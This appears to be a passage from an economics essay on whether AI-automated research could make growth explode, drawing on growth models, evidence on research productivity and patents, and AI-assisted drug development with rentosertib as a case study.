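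When a model separates capability from efficiency, a software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, there is a huge supply of AI labour for tasks AI can already do, but the remaining tasks still need people, which slows progress. If only capability improves, the same computing is spread over more tasks without adding any AI labour. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, defined as the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, the return counts doublings of the maximum that research could achieve with unlimited computing. Growth accelerates only if both returns are above one.

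The efficiency calculation compares the fall in computing needed for a given task, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks have a Pareto tail, each doubling automates a constant fraction of the remaining work, which Tadepalli puts at 60%. After removing the part of the trend due to more computing, the return to capability is 3.45.

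In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, the return to efficiency is above one 56% of the time, and the return to capability 85% of the time. Both are above one in 49% of the simulations, so a forecaster who looked at only one would be too confident of an explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing that laboratories need for training and experiments.

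The capability estimate seems too large for the evidence behind it. At the full pace of the time-horizon trend, AI would take over 92% of the remaining human work every year, and that figure is inferred from the lengths of just 96 test tasks. Tasks also may not be separate units. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who has to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it with him on a call. A language model might write the email faster, but Mishkin would then have to learn the model's wording before the call, so writing it herself takes less time overall. A count of automatable tasks would include the email, even though automating it would save no time.

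Another part of AI research is taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In the AI Futures Model, a forecast of how quickly AI could automate its own development, better taste can produce an explosion even if nothing else improves. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and finds that AI taste improves faster than the model assumed. The new estimate raises the share of simulations with an explosion from 51% to 88%. This result depends on assumptions about the aspects of taste that the test does not measure.

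*TasteVal* also examines a second forecasting model, which counts only how much research work AI gets out of each unit of computing. That effect was about 0.09 per point on an index of AI capability, below the 0.154 needed for an explosion. Taste would add to it, because well-chosen experiments produce more progress from the same computing. Distinguishing taste from the amount of research work therefore makes an explosion more likely, whereas Tadepalli's distinction made it less likely.

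### Better processes and new products

"Second-wave" growth models offer a different explanation from Jones's equation for why growth did not accelerate as research effort rose. They separate improving existing products from inventing new ones. A larger population supports more researchers but also more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Productivity in each product then grows at a constant rate, even though ideas do not get harder to find.

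Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, takes the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who in the 1930s studied the history of ship design. Gilfillan noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. James Watt devised a mechanism to guide the piston rod in his steam engine, and a 1901 book showed 20 different ways of doing the same job. Having a choice is useful, but improving each version takes separate research.

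In Young's model, a firm that wants to sell a product in the next period must first pay a fixed cost in labour:

cost = f·e^(μq)

Here q is the ratio of the product's new quality to the best quality so far, and f and μ are constants. Raising q by 1% raises the cost by μq%. Firms improve quality until another 1% would raise cost and sales by the same percentage. If 1% better quality brings 5% more sales, they stop at q = 5/μ. With μ = 4.9, quality grows by 2% each period.

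Quality grows at 2% whatever the size of the population. Doubling the population doubles the number of products, and the extra variety raises output per person once, by about 15%.

A model with a single A would count both the 2% and the 15% as technology. The difference matters when AI multiplies the number of researchers, because they could improve existing products or invent new ones. Trammell observes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that people forecasting the effects of advanced AI have almost always used Jones's approach. He thinks the rising difficulty of finding ideas explains most of the fall in research productivity, but he is reluctant to dismiss a view that many growth theorists hold.

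Evidence from individual products has not settled the question. Bloom and co-authors (2020) showed that even within single product lines, steady progress has needed more and more research. But Aghion and co-authors (2025) reply that entrepreneurs may replace a product with a new one when it becomes too hard to improve.

Trammell found that nearly all second-wave models have a strange implication: a society could reach infinite output arbitrarily quickly by rapidly reducing its range of products and moving the researchers to those that remained. The models assume that a constant number of researchers per product gives constant growth, so putting more of them on each product makes growth accelerate. They also assume that enough of the remaining products can make up for the lost variety. Any country or large firm could have tried this, and the gains would have been enormous. *The Extreme Inefficiency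 of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper developing this argument, calculates that permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in income.

Young's model is the exception, because the labour it requires rises very steeply with the speed at which a single product improves. With the numbers above, a thousand times as much labour on one product raises its growth from 2% to 143% per period, and a million times as much raises it only to 284%. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, a thousandfold rise in research effort initially makes growth a thousand times as fast.

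Trammell draws two opposite conclusions about automation, depending on how one avoids the strange implication. One way is to assume that research on any one product has severely diminishing returns, as in Young's model, perhaps with a maximum rate of improvement that no number of researchers could exceed. Full automation would still make growth accelerate, because robots could build more robots and would gradually get better at it. If the stock of robots initially grew by 20% a year and their efficiency at building robots improved by 2% a year, the growth rate would reach 40% after 35 years and 80% after 70, and would keep rising without ever becoming infinite.

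Alternatively, the models may be right and the economy may have wasted most of its research on near-duplicates, because each entrepreneur needs a separate patent or trade secret. Automated researchers that coordinated better could then produce extremely fast growth even if they were no more numerous or capable than human researchers. Trammell considers this much less plausible, and it is hard to see why nobody would have taken advantage of such large gains. The working paper also doubts Young's solution, calling severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and pointing out that they come close to assuming the result the model is supposed to explain. These models weaken the case for relying entirely on Jones's equation, but they do not provide a better equation.

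### How much research can run at once

Diminishing returns also matter outside second-wave models. With λ = 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by 41%, however many researchers there already are. This implies that a large enough team could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

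Research would go faster if the factory had a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and treats them as a separate input to research. Another example is the agent teams that Anthropic has developed, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If P is the amount of research effort that current tools can absorb, then:

effective research effort = the smaller of R and P

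Two things limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. Some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trying every possible model at once would not avoid these limits, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

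Trammell thinks that P has usually risen quickly enough in the past for the shortage of researchers to matter more. If so, historical data show what happens when R is the smaller number and reveal little about P. Automating research could raise R so fast that P becomes the limit. There are then three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast holds.
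- If it improves more slowly than that, but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

The table gives an example with λ = 1 and β = 0.5. AI does all the research, so R rises by 1% with each 1% rise in A. If P rises more slowly than R, P is the limit from the start.

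| Rise in P for each 1% rise in A | Change in growth rate when A doubles | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | Up 41% | As in the usual model |
| 0.75% | Up 19% | Twice as long |
| 0.5% | None | Never |

If P rose by less than 0.5%, growth would slow. All these rows have the same λ and β, so a forecaster with perfect estimates of both still could not know which row applies.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in P, but research effort could eventually catch up with it. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, although developers could eventually make AI researchers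 more varied than human ones.

Trammell proposes measuring how P behaves by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. The problem could be to make the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Keeping the time fixed separates the limits of working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research advances. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

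The experiment would test coordination well but waiting time less well. A small model trains quickly, so agents can run many experiments one after another, whereas a single training run for a leading model can take months. The results might therefore understate the limit for the most advanced systems. A cheaper approach would be to work out which past improvements to NanoGPT people could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

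### The cost of extra variables

An extra variable can raise or lower a forecast, depending largely on how it enters the equations. The chip loop adds a term to the condition for an explosion, so it can only make one more likely. Parallelization technology limits research effort, so with everything else unchanged it can only slow growth. A modeller can therefore raise or lower the forecast by choosing which variables to add, even if each addition is realistic.

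Accounting for a limit on research can raise a growth forecast if AI removes that limit. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell points out that slow communication between human brains may have held back research. Writing and the internet reduced the problem gradually, but a single large AI system that did the work of several people could reduce it much faster. A forecast that used a constant λ estimated from human research would then be too low.

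Adding variables also means estimating more parameters. The simplest condition for an explosion depends on one ratio, λ/β. With two technologies that affect each other, the condition depends on a matrix with four entries, and with ten technologies the matrix has a hundred. Economists can measure productivity by industry, but this doesn't show how much a discovery in one industry helped researchers in another. The modeller therefore has to guess many of the entries, and near the threshold a small error can change the forecast from slowing growth to an explosion.

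Even two or three new parameters can be difficult to estimate. Tadepalli's efficiency measure draws on four estimates, one from the falling cost of running models and three from the falling cost of training them, and published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. Using a single variable would leave this uncertainty in place and hide the assumption that capability and efficiency always improve together.

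Some parameters matter much more than others. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth explodes, while knowing the elasticity of substitution between tasks would remove 2%. This is a strong reason to separate efficiency from capability and measure efficiency better, but a much weaker reason to refine every part of the model. Whether to add parallelization technology is harder to judge, because researchers have barely begun to study how quickly it improves.

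## Does research still turn into productivity?

Productivity growth has not kept up with research effort, either because ideas have become harder to find or because each idea raises productivity less. Some economists have tried to measure ideas directly to find out which explanation is right.

### More researchers, the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (working paper 2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) provides the best-known evidence that discovery has become harder. It calculates research productivity, or growth per researcher, for individual products, companies and the whole economy.

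"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the computer chip as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, which is growth of about 35% a year. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 6.8% a year. The paper also reports that research productivity fell by about 5% a year in work to raise crop yields and to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the publicly traded companies in the sample.

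"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth across the whole American economy in each decade with spending on research and other intellectual property, which includes software, books and films. It divides this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Since the 1930s, this measure of research effort has risen 23-fold, and research productivity, or TFP growth per researcher, has fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because TFP growth itself has slowed only by a factor of 1.8.

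Research productivity can fall rapidly even where progress is not hard to sustain. It fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, where it fell 5.1% a year, but chips also improved far faster. Each doubling of the number of transistors took only about 14% more research effort, so β is about 0.2 for chips, compared with about 3 for the whole economy. If λ is 1, chips easily meet the condition for machine researchers to accelerate growth (λ > β), but the whole economy does not.

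### What counts as an idea

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage increase in productivity, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth. They call this definition convenient and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show how much measured research productivity depends on this choice. The number of transistors on a chip was rising about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971. The same data on chips and researchers imply that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over that period if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

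Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in different units for different cases. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen by fairly steady amounts. For crops, they count percentage growth in yields, even though yields have also risen by steady amounts. If economists always choose the unit that makes progress look steady, measured research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is advancing.

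This is a good objection to the word "ideas" and to comparing the cases with one another, but a weaker one to using the results in a growth forecast. The first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Adding another 2,300 would have doubled that number, but would make no noticeable difference to a chip with billions. Growth is a percentage, so a forecaster needs to know how much research the next percentage gain will take. Changing the unit changes φ and σ together, but doesn't change how much research is needed.

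Guzey and colleagues also argue that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. But the chip and crop studies measure progress directly, so the known problems with TFP cannot explain their results.

Even the chip study does not separate discovery from development. A chip enters the data only once a company can manufacture it, so the number of transistors measures technology in use. Companies' R&D budgets pay for development as well as research. The 18-fold rise in effort could therefore mean that good designs have become harder to think of, or that they have become harder to manufacture.

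### Patents as a count of ideas

Researchers can use patents to count ideas before those ideas affect productivity. Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, used American data from 1948 to 1997. They measured the flow of new ideas by each year's patent applications, and the stock of ideas by adding up past applications and writing off 15% of the total each year. They then estimated the long-run relationships between patents, the number of scientists and engineers, and total factor productivity.

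Abdih and Joutz found that, with the number of researchers held constant, a 1% larger stock of patents was associated with 1.4% more new patents a year, or 1% more when they counted only domestic patents in the stock. These estimates of φ are at least as high as the value of one that Romer assumed. But a 1% larger stock was associated with only 0.108% higher TFP. Abdih and Joutz describe this as a gain of about 10% from doubling the stock, although an exponent of 0.108 gives 8%. They note that in 2000 Michael Porter and Scott Stern estimated φ at one for a group of OECD countries and found a similarly small effect on TFP.

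Taken at face value, these results mean that past discoveries help researchers a great deal but do little for production. σ would be about 0.1, and the patent stock would have to become about 600 times as large to double TFP on its own.

But the evidence for a high φ is weak. If patenting grows by 2% a year for any reason, a stock of patents that loses 15% a year will settle at about six times the number of new patents each year. The two will then rise in proportion, even if researchers learn nothing from earlier patents.

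In the estimates, new patent applications also fell by 2.3% a year for a given stock of patents and number of researchers. Abdih and Joutz suggest that inventors became less inclined to patent because dealing with the patent system grew more expensive. The same decline would appear if ideas were becoming harder to find.

The estimate of σ is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.14, so the data are compatible both with no effect on TFP and with a σ of 0.36, the bottom of Kortum's range.

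Abdih and Joutz consider three explanations for the small effect on productivity:

- **Patents may be a poor measure of ideas.** They doubt that this is the main reason, because they found no long-run relationship between TFP and the number of scientists and engineers when they left patents out altogether.
- **Ideas may spread slowly.** Patenting rose sharply from the mid-1980s, and much of the benefit may have come after their data end. They find this explanation more plausible.
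- **Research may crowd out other innovations.** Diego Comin and Sunil Mulani argue that R&D makes leading firms less secure, which reduces their incentive to develop things like mass production or the credit card. These innovations raise productivity but are hard to patent.

In 2007, Roberto Samaniego proposed another explanation: ideas raise output through investment. TFP can leave out this growth. Suppose new ideas make the machines that a dollar buys 3% better each year. Statisticians who adjust for quality will record 3% more capital. If capital earns a third of income, they will credit 1 percentage point of output growth to capital and none to TFP. Greenwood and colleagues attributed most postwar American growth to better capital goods, so the omission could be large. An estimate of σ based on TFP would then be too low, even if firms were putting new ideas to use quickly.

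### Patents at every American firm

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. It matches American patents to census records of private firms from 1977 to 2021, which makes it possible to test each link separately.

| Measure | Start of the data | End of the data |
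|---|---|---|
| Patents per dollar of R&D, after inflation | 1 | About 1.5 |
| Extra patents when a firm doubles its R&D | 20% | 39% |
| Extra growth in sales per worker when a firm's patent stock grows 10 points faster over five years | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |

None of these figures suggests that research has become less effective. The result for patents per dollar depends on including all firms. Among publicly traded companies, the ratio ended lower than it began, as earlier studies had found. But patenting has shifted away from the firms those studies covered. Manufacturers received more than 70% of patents in the 1970s and 30% in the 2010s.

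Fort and colleagues adjust R&D spending for consumer price inflation. If researchers' pay has risen faster than consumer prices, the same adjusted spending now hires fewer researchers, so patents per researcher have risen even more than patents per dollar.

One result fits Fort and colleagues' conclusion less well. They also estimated how many patents firms produced in each five-year period, after allowing for changes in research. This number fell steadily in only two of 18 versions, but one of these was the most direct comparison, between patents granted and R&D spending. Patents grew much more slowly than would be expected from R&D spending alone. They acknowledge that this gives some support to the view that patents are getting harder to find.

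A bigger problem is that a simple count weights all patents equally and leaves out ideas that firms keep secret. To allow for differences in quality, Fort and colleagues also count breakthrough patents and citations from other firms. Breakthrough patents per dollar of R&D surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

These measures help only partly. When more patents appear each year, more of them can cite earlier ones. And the breakthrough measure compares each patent with the average for its year, so the number of breakthroughs would not fall if all patents became less original together.

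The third row of the table is better evidence about the quality of patents. Patents became a stronger predictor of growth in sales per worker, and the opposite should have happened if firms were increasingly patenting trivial ideas. This does not prove that the patents caused the growth, because a firm with a successful product may both sell more and patent more.

Fort and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the sales growth of patenting firms into parts attributed to patents, to employment and to everything else. Patents account for 27% of the growth over forty years. The "everything else" part slowed down. Between 1982 and 2007, it added 4 to 19 percentage points every five years, although the highest figure partly reflects the addition of finance to the data. Between 2007 and 2017, it subtracted 1 to 3 points every five years, while patents still added 2.

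Some of the missing growth may have taken place abroad. Many American firms now design products at home and manufacture them in other countries. The data include only sales by the firms' American establishments, so an idea that raised output at a factory in Vietnam might hardly appear in them.

### What a firm gains and what the economy gains

Fort and colleagues' results mainly show how a firm's own patents relate to its own growth. Any benefit that all firms get from one another's ideas is counted under "everything else", so the results do not settle whether σ has fallen for the economy as a whole.

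Suppose the stock of ideas grows by 4% a year, and each 1% rise increases productivity by 0.1% through firms' own ideas and by 0.4% through ideas they pick up from others. σ, the sum of the two effects, is then 0.5, and productivity grows by 2% a year. If ideas spread less easily and the second effect drops to 0.15%, σ falls to 0.25 and growth falls to 1%. A study of firms' own patents would still find an effect of 0.1 before and after the drop, and would attribute the whole slowdown to a decline in other factors.

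Fort and colleagues consider this a real possibility. They cite research suggesting that knowledge has spread less readily between American firms since 1980. Their finding that patents are still associated with growth is therefore compatible with a large fall in σ.

A firm's gain from research can also exceed the economy's gain, because the firm takes some of it from rivals. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimated how much an American manufacturer's revenue rose with its accumulated R&D between 1976 and 2018, after allowing for labour, capital and materials. The estimated return on an extra dollar of R&D has doubled since the 1970s, whether they assume that 10% or 30% of a firm's research becomes obsolete each year.

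Another argument against a fall of 8% to 10% a year in firms' research productivity is that managers should have noticed it and cut their R&D budgets, but they have increased them. This argument isn't decisive, because a larger market can justify hiring more researchers even if each one achieves a smaller percentage gain. A 1% improvement is worth far more to a company that sells a billion chips than to one that sells a million.

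The doubling of returns is puzzling, because firms should keep adding research until the return just covers the cost. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of R&D have fallen, which should have reduced the return firms require. Ando and colleagues conclude that research must now become obsolete faster, so firms need a higher return while it lasts. Their example is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979. More than 18 rivals developed competing features, and Lotus soon took over the market with a program released in 1983. In their data, this kind of competition has risen sharply since 1990.

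Faster obsolescence cannot explain slow growth by itself. In the model that Ando and colleagues use, a product becomes obsolete because someone has made a better one, so more frequent replacement should raise growth. Average quality rises by about 2% a year if rivals replace 10% of products with ones that are 20% better, or if they replace 20% of products with ones that are 10% better. For growth to stay flat while replacement sped up, each new product must have been a smaller improvement on the one it replaced. That would mean each idea added less to technology, even though each firm earned more from its research.

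Ando and colleagues also measure revenue, which depends on prices as well as output, so some of the higher return may come from firms gaining the power to charge more. Fort and colleagues show that manufacturers now account for a minority of patents.

Tadepalli goes furthest in arguing for a conversion problem, writing in the magazine Asterisk that researchers are as inventive as ever but markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms. Part of the evidence comes from Ryan Decker and co-authors, who found that the average American firm's productivity had grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share.

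For example, in an economy with two equally large firms, one with a productivity of 100 and the other of 150, average productivity is 125. If the better firm gains 2 percentage points of market share in a year, the average rises by 0.8% without either firm improving. If market shares then stop changing, this growth stops, even though both firms are as inventive as before.

This mechanism could explain much of a slowdown lasting a decade or two. It is less useful for explaining growth over a century, because the better firm cannot gain market share forever. It also applies to old ideas as much as new ones. For example, a local regulation may let a badly managed warehouse keep its customers, which has little to do with research.

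Another part of Tadepalli's evidence now looks weaker. The 2025 draft of Fort and colleagues' paper reported that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. Tadepalli took this as a sign that firms were making better technologies for smaller rewards, but the main text of the 2026 version omits the result. Tadepalli also acknowledges that nobody has established why markets would have become less efficient. Possible causes include market power, regulation and poor access to finance.

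### Dividing up the fall

The findings of Bloom and colleagues are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, though they seem to conflict. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, while Fort and colleagues mostly measure new patents per unit of research. As the stock of ideas grows, the same number of new ideas is a smaller percentage of it.

In the table's example, each researcher finds four ideas every year. The number of researchers grows by 4% a year, so after 52 years there are eight times as many.

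| | Start | 52 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 80 |
| New ideas per researcher each year | 4 | 4 |
| Stock of ideas | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Growth of the stock | 4% | 4% |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| TFP growth | 2% | 1% |
| TFP growth per researcher | 0.2% | 0.0125% |

Measured research productivity falls 16-fold. Discovery accounts for a factor of eight, because it now takes eight times as many researchers to make the stock grow by 4%. Conversion accounts for the other factor of two, because each 1% rise in the stock adds half as much to TFP.

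Restoring σ to 0.5 would only double research productivity, so markets can't explain the whole 16-fold fall. An economist who counted patents might still blame markets for all of it, because patents per researcher would not have changed. An economist who used a single variable would blame the whole fall on discovery. If TFP growth declined evenly from 2% to 1%, TFP would rise about 2.2-fold over the 52 years, and the 16-fold fall in research productivity would imply a β of about 3.6. If σ had stayed at 0.5, β would be 2.

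The same reasoning limits how much weaker conversion can explain in the real data. Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, and slower TFP growth accounts for a factor of 1.8. If the stock of ideas grew at a steady rate, weaker conversion explains at most that much. Fort and colleagues find that the growth rate of the American patent stock has risen since 1977. If the growth rate of ideas doubled, weaker conversion would account for a factor of about 3.6 and harder discovery for about 11.

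Most of the long-run fall therefore reflects more researchers working to expand a larger stock of ideas, unless the growth of ideas has sped up far more than that. Duplicated work or scarce research equipment could explain part of this even if ideas themselves are no harder to find. Weaker conversion of ideas into productivity is more likely to explain the slower growth since the early 2000s than the whole pattern since the 1930s.

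### What more researchers would achieve

Suppose that AI raises research effort tenfold at the end of the example, when TFP is growing by 1% a year. Human and AI researchers are equally productive, and effort then grows by 4% a year, as before. The table compares three explanations of the earlier slowdown. In the last row, σ never fell, but something unrelated to ideas, such as worse allocation of workers between firms, lowers annual growth by 1 percentage point.

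| Explanation | TFP growth just after the rise | Eventual gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery became harder (single variable, β = 3.6) | 10% | 1.9 times |
| Each idea adds less (σ = 0.25) | 10% | 1.8 times |
| Each idea adds as much as before (σ = 0.5), but other factors reduce growth | 19% | 3.2 times |

The first two rows are almost the same. A forecaster who uses a single-variable model and attributes a conversion problem to discovery still gets roughly the right answer here, because the estimate of β already includes the lower σ. The forecast would be too high if σ kept falling and too low if σ recovered.

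The mistake matters more for deciding what else to do. If σ has fallen, restoring it to 0.5 would raise TFP growth from 1% to 2% without any extra researchers, and every later discovery would add twice as much to TFP. To get lasting growth of 2% from research alone, research effort would have to grow by 8% a year instead of 4%.

The last row gives much more reason for optimism about AI researchers, because whatever is holding growth back would not reduce the value of new ideas. Fort and colleagues' results seem to support this row, since firms' own patents predict growth as well as ever while other factors have deteriorated. But if those other factors include ideas spreading less easily between firms, the second row is closer to the truth. To tell which row is right, economists would need to measure whether a firm's productivity responds less to other firms' discoveries than it used to. Fort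 and colleagues call this the natural next step.

Early reports from companies that use AI researchers will not settle whether research still turns into productivity. A company's return on research includes profit from customers it takes from rivals, so many firms could earn excellent returns while productivity in the whole economy rose only slowly.

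## Can AI speed the steps between an idea and its use?

Using one variable for ideas and technology does little harm if AI speeds up the discovery of ideas and their conversion into technology equally. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, with an adoption rate of 0.1 and ideas growing at 2% a year, technology in use settles at 83% of the stock of ideas. If AI raises the growth of ideas to 20% a year and makes conversion ten times as fast, the share stays at 83%. If AI speeds up only discovery, the share falls to 33%, and a one-variable model that was accurate before would then overstate technology in use by a factor of 2.5.

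Medicine is a good place to see how much AI helps turn ideas into usable technology, because AI already designs drugs and companies announce when they reach each later step. It is also a hard case, because a drug company has to spend years testing a new molecule on people, whereas a software company can release a new program as soon as it works.

### One drug, from target to patient

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. One program searched tissue data, scientific papers and patents for proteins that might drive the scarring, and ranked one called TNIK highly. Another generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the promising ones.

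Going from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine says this usually takes 2.5 to 4 years. The company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase III trial, the large final test before approval, in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Its schedule puts approval about four years later, in September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). The dates below for the remaining steps come from the same schedule.

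| Step | Dates | Length | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and prototype | End of 2019 to about mid-2021 | 1.5 years | Choose targets and design molecules |
| Early trials, and preparing the final one | Mid-2021 to September 2026 | 5.2 years | Draft trial plans and help predict results |
| Recruiting 320 patients for the final trial | September 2026 to November 2028 | 2.2 years | Match patients to trials |
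| Treating the last patients and analysing the results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 1.1 years | Monitor data and draft reports |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 | 0.8 years | Draft documents |
| Investment and adoption | After approval | Unknown | Too early to tell for this drug |

The whole path takes nearly 11 years. At the usual pace of discovery it would have taken 12 to 13, so AI has shortened it by between 8% and 19%. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if discovery had taken no time, the path would still take more than nine years.

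The drug could still fail. The evidence that it works comes from 71 patients, who took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group.

Treatment takes up little of the nine years. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in that trial and will take it for 52 weeks in the final one. Recruiting 320 people will take longer than treating them, because each of the about 50 hospitals and clinics will find one patient every four months on average. Much of the delay therefore comes from organising the trials, which AI might be able to speed up.

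### Faster trials

So far, the savings from using AI in trials are small or uncertain. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) reports an estimate by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development that an AI agent for monitoring trials could shorten the development of a cancer drug by about ten weeks. Ten weeks is about 5% of rentosertib's last four years. The estimate comes from a model based partly on actual use of the agent, and people would still have to check the agent's work.

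Drug companies report much larger savings in paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a 2026 review, lists several of these claims. Merck says AI cut the time to draft a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Takeda and the software company Weave Bio say they cut the time to write an application to begin human testing from about 100 hours to 4, though they tried it only twice. Nobody has independently replicated any of these results. Faster writing also reduces total calendar time by a smaller percentage than it reduces writing time. One software company says a trial report takes an average of 83 days to complete after the data are final, and writing takes only about four weeks of that.

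Recruitment could matter more. According to Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge*, difficulty enrolling patients significantly delays 80% of trials. TrialGPT, from the US National Institutes of Health, matches patients to trials almost as accurately as experts, in 40% less time. But patients still have to agree to take part and be able to reach a site. If AI halved rentosertib's recruitment time and eliminated the three months set aside for preparing the application, the last four years would shrink to two years and eight months.

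AI might also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Some companies build "digital twins", models that predict how a patient would have fared on a placebo, and early results suggest these can make placebo groups about 35% smaller. If half of rentosertib's 320 patients were to receive a placebo, a 35% cut would mean recruiting 56 fewer people and save about four and a half months. Regulators would first have to accept the predictions as a substitute for real patients.

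The largest time savings may depend on regulators. In April 2026 the American drug regulator, the FDA, announced two trials that send it results in real time. The FDA's *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program* explains that this could eliminate most of the pause between phases of testing. Marty Makary, a former head of the agency, has said paperwork and data transfers take up almost half of the time between a Phase I trial and an application for approval. Eliminating all of that time would save far more than AI has saved in discovering rentosertib. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) reports that the FDA's head of AI expects to save "months, if not years".

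None of this shows up in industry averages yet. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that drug development took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, because trials and the gaps between them grew longer. But drugs take about ten years to develop, so most of those that finished in 2025 went through the early steps before today's AI existed.

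### Better drugs

AI might also shorten the time between an idea and its use by producing ideas that are more likely to work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to show that the drug works.

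Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease, and 84% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But each trial has to run until enough patients have broken a bone, so it typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Knowing in advance which drugs will probably work has not made the trials short. Their cost has discouraged companies from developing more osteoporosis drugs, and only two are now in late-stage development.

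Using an earlier sign of success could shorten such trials. For osteoporosis the obvious choice is bone density, which changes long before enough fractures occur to compare two groups. AI can help find markers like this, but researchers spent 12 years getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding incentives and a slow regulatory process, and thinks the science was good enough much earlier.

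Better drugs would yield more medicines from the same number of trials, even though Teslo is right about the length of trials. About 90% of the drugs that enter human testing fail. If none failed, the same number of candidates would produce ten times as many medicines, although companies would have to run many more final-stage trials. If the number of final-stage trials could not rise, drugs that never failed would increase approvals by at most 73%, because 58% of those trials already succeed.

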